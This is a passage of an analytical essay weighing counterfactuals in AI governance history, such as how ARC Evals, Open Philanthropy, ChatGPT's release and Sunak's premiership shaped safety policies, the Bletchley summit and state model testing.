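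ARC Evals had fewer obvious substitutes. Without it, several companies might still have written safety policies after ChatGPT, but policies tying capability thresholds to a promise to pause would probably have appeared later, or not at all. Two facts support this judgement: Anthropic explicitly credited ARC Evals, and no earlier independent version appeared in China or the EU. The judgement is only moderately certain, because Anthropic's founders knew the same researchers and might have developed the idea themselves.

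The five-group calculation is too reassuring because groups that share a funder are not independent. Without Open Philanthropy, several of them might all have had less to offer. Open Philanthropy may therefore have affected the supply of proposals more than any single recipient did. Other donors could have replaced some of its money, but there is no good way to estimate how much.

The effect of ChatGPT on timing is much clearer. Britain's March 2023 white paper gave existential risk little attention, and Sunak announced a safety institute seven months later. Without ChatGPT and GPT-4, a Bletchley summit or an executive order on frontier models would have been very unlikely that year. The EU would almost certainly still have passed an AI Act, since the Commission had proposed it in 2021, but probably without a special tier for the most capable models.

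Strong demand for action doesn't explain which proposals governments chose. *Advanced AI Governance* lists licensing, international research centres, new treaties, and temporary or permanent pauses among the proposed options. Governments mostly preferred reports, tests and voluntary commitments, which were easier to adopt and didn't require them to stop anyone. ChatGPT therefore raised the chances of some action much more than those of any given proposal. The claim that any available proposal would have succeeded is very probably wrong.

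Political accident mattered most in Britain. Sunak became prime minister on 25 October 2022, after his predecessor's government collapsed in under two months. OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks later. Under another leader, Britain would probably still have tested AI systems somewhere in government, but it might not have held a summit or opened a well-funded institute in 2023. This judgement deserves moderate confidence because it rests partly on recollections of what Sunak said and did in a few meetings.

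The American case is easier to assess because a very different administration followed. Trump revoked the reporting duty, so he probably would not have introduced it had he been president in 2023. But in June 2026 he created his own voluntary programme for testing unreleased models. State testing therefore seems to depend less than the reporting duty on who is in office, at least once models are good enough at hacking to worry security officials. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Trump inherited an agency and agreements with companies from the previous administration.

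It is hardest to judge what would have happened without MIRI and FHI. Good's 1965 argument would still have existed, and machine-learning researchers might have begun to worry about control when their models improved. But Open Philanthropy says that talking to MIRI helped lead it to AI risk. If it had started working on AI risk five years later, GovAI and ARC might have had far fewer people in 2023, and Biden's order might not have mentioned evasion of human control. That seems only slightly more likely than not, because a few scientists and one large donor could have reached the same concern in another way.
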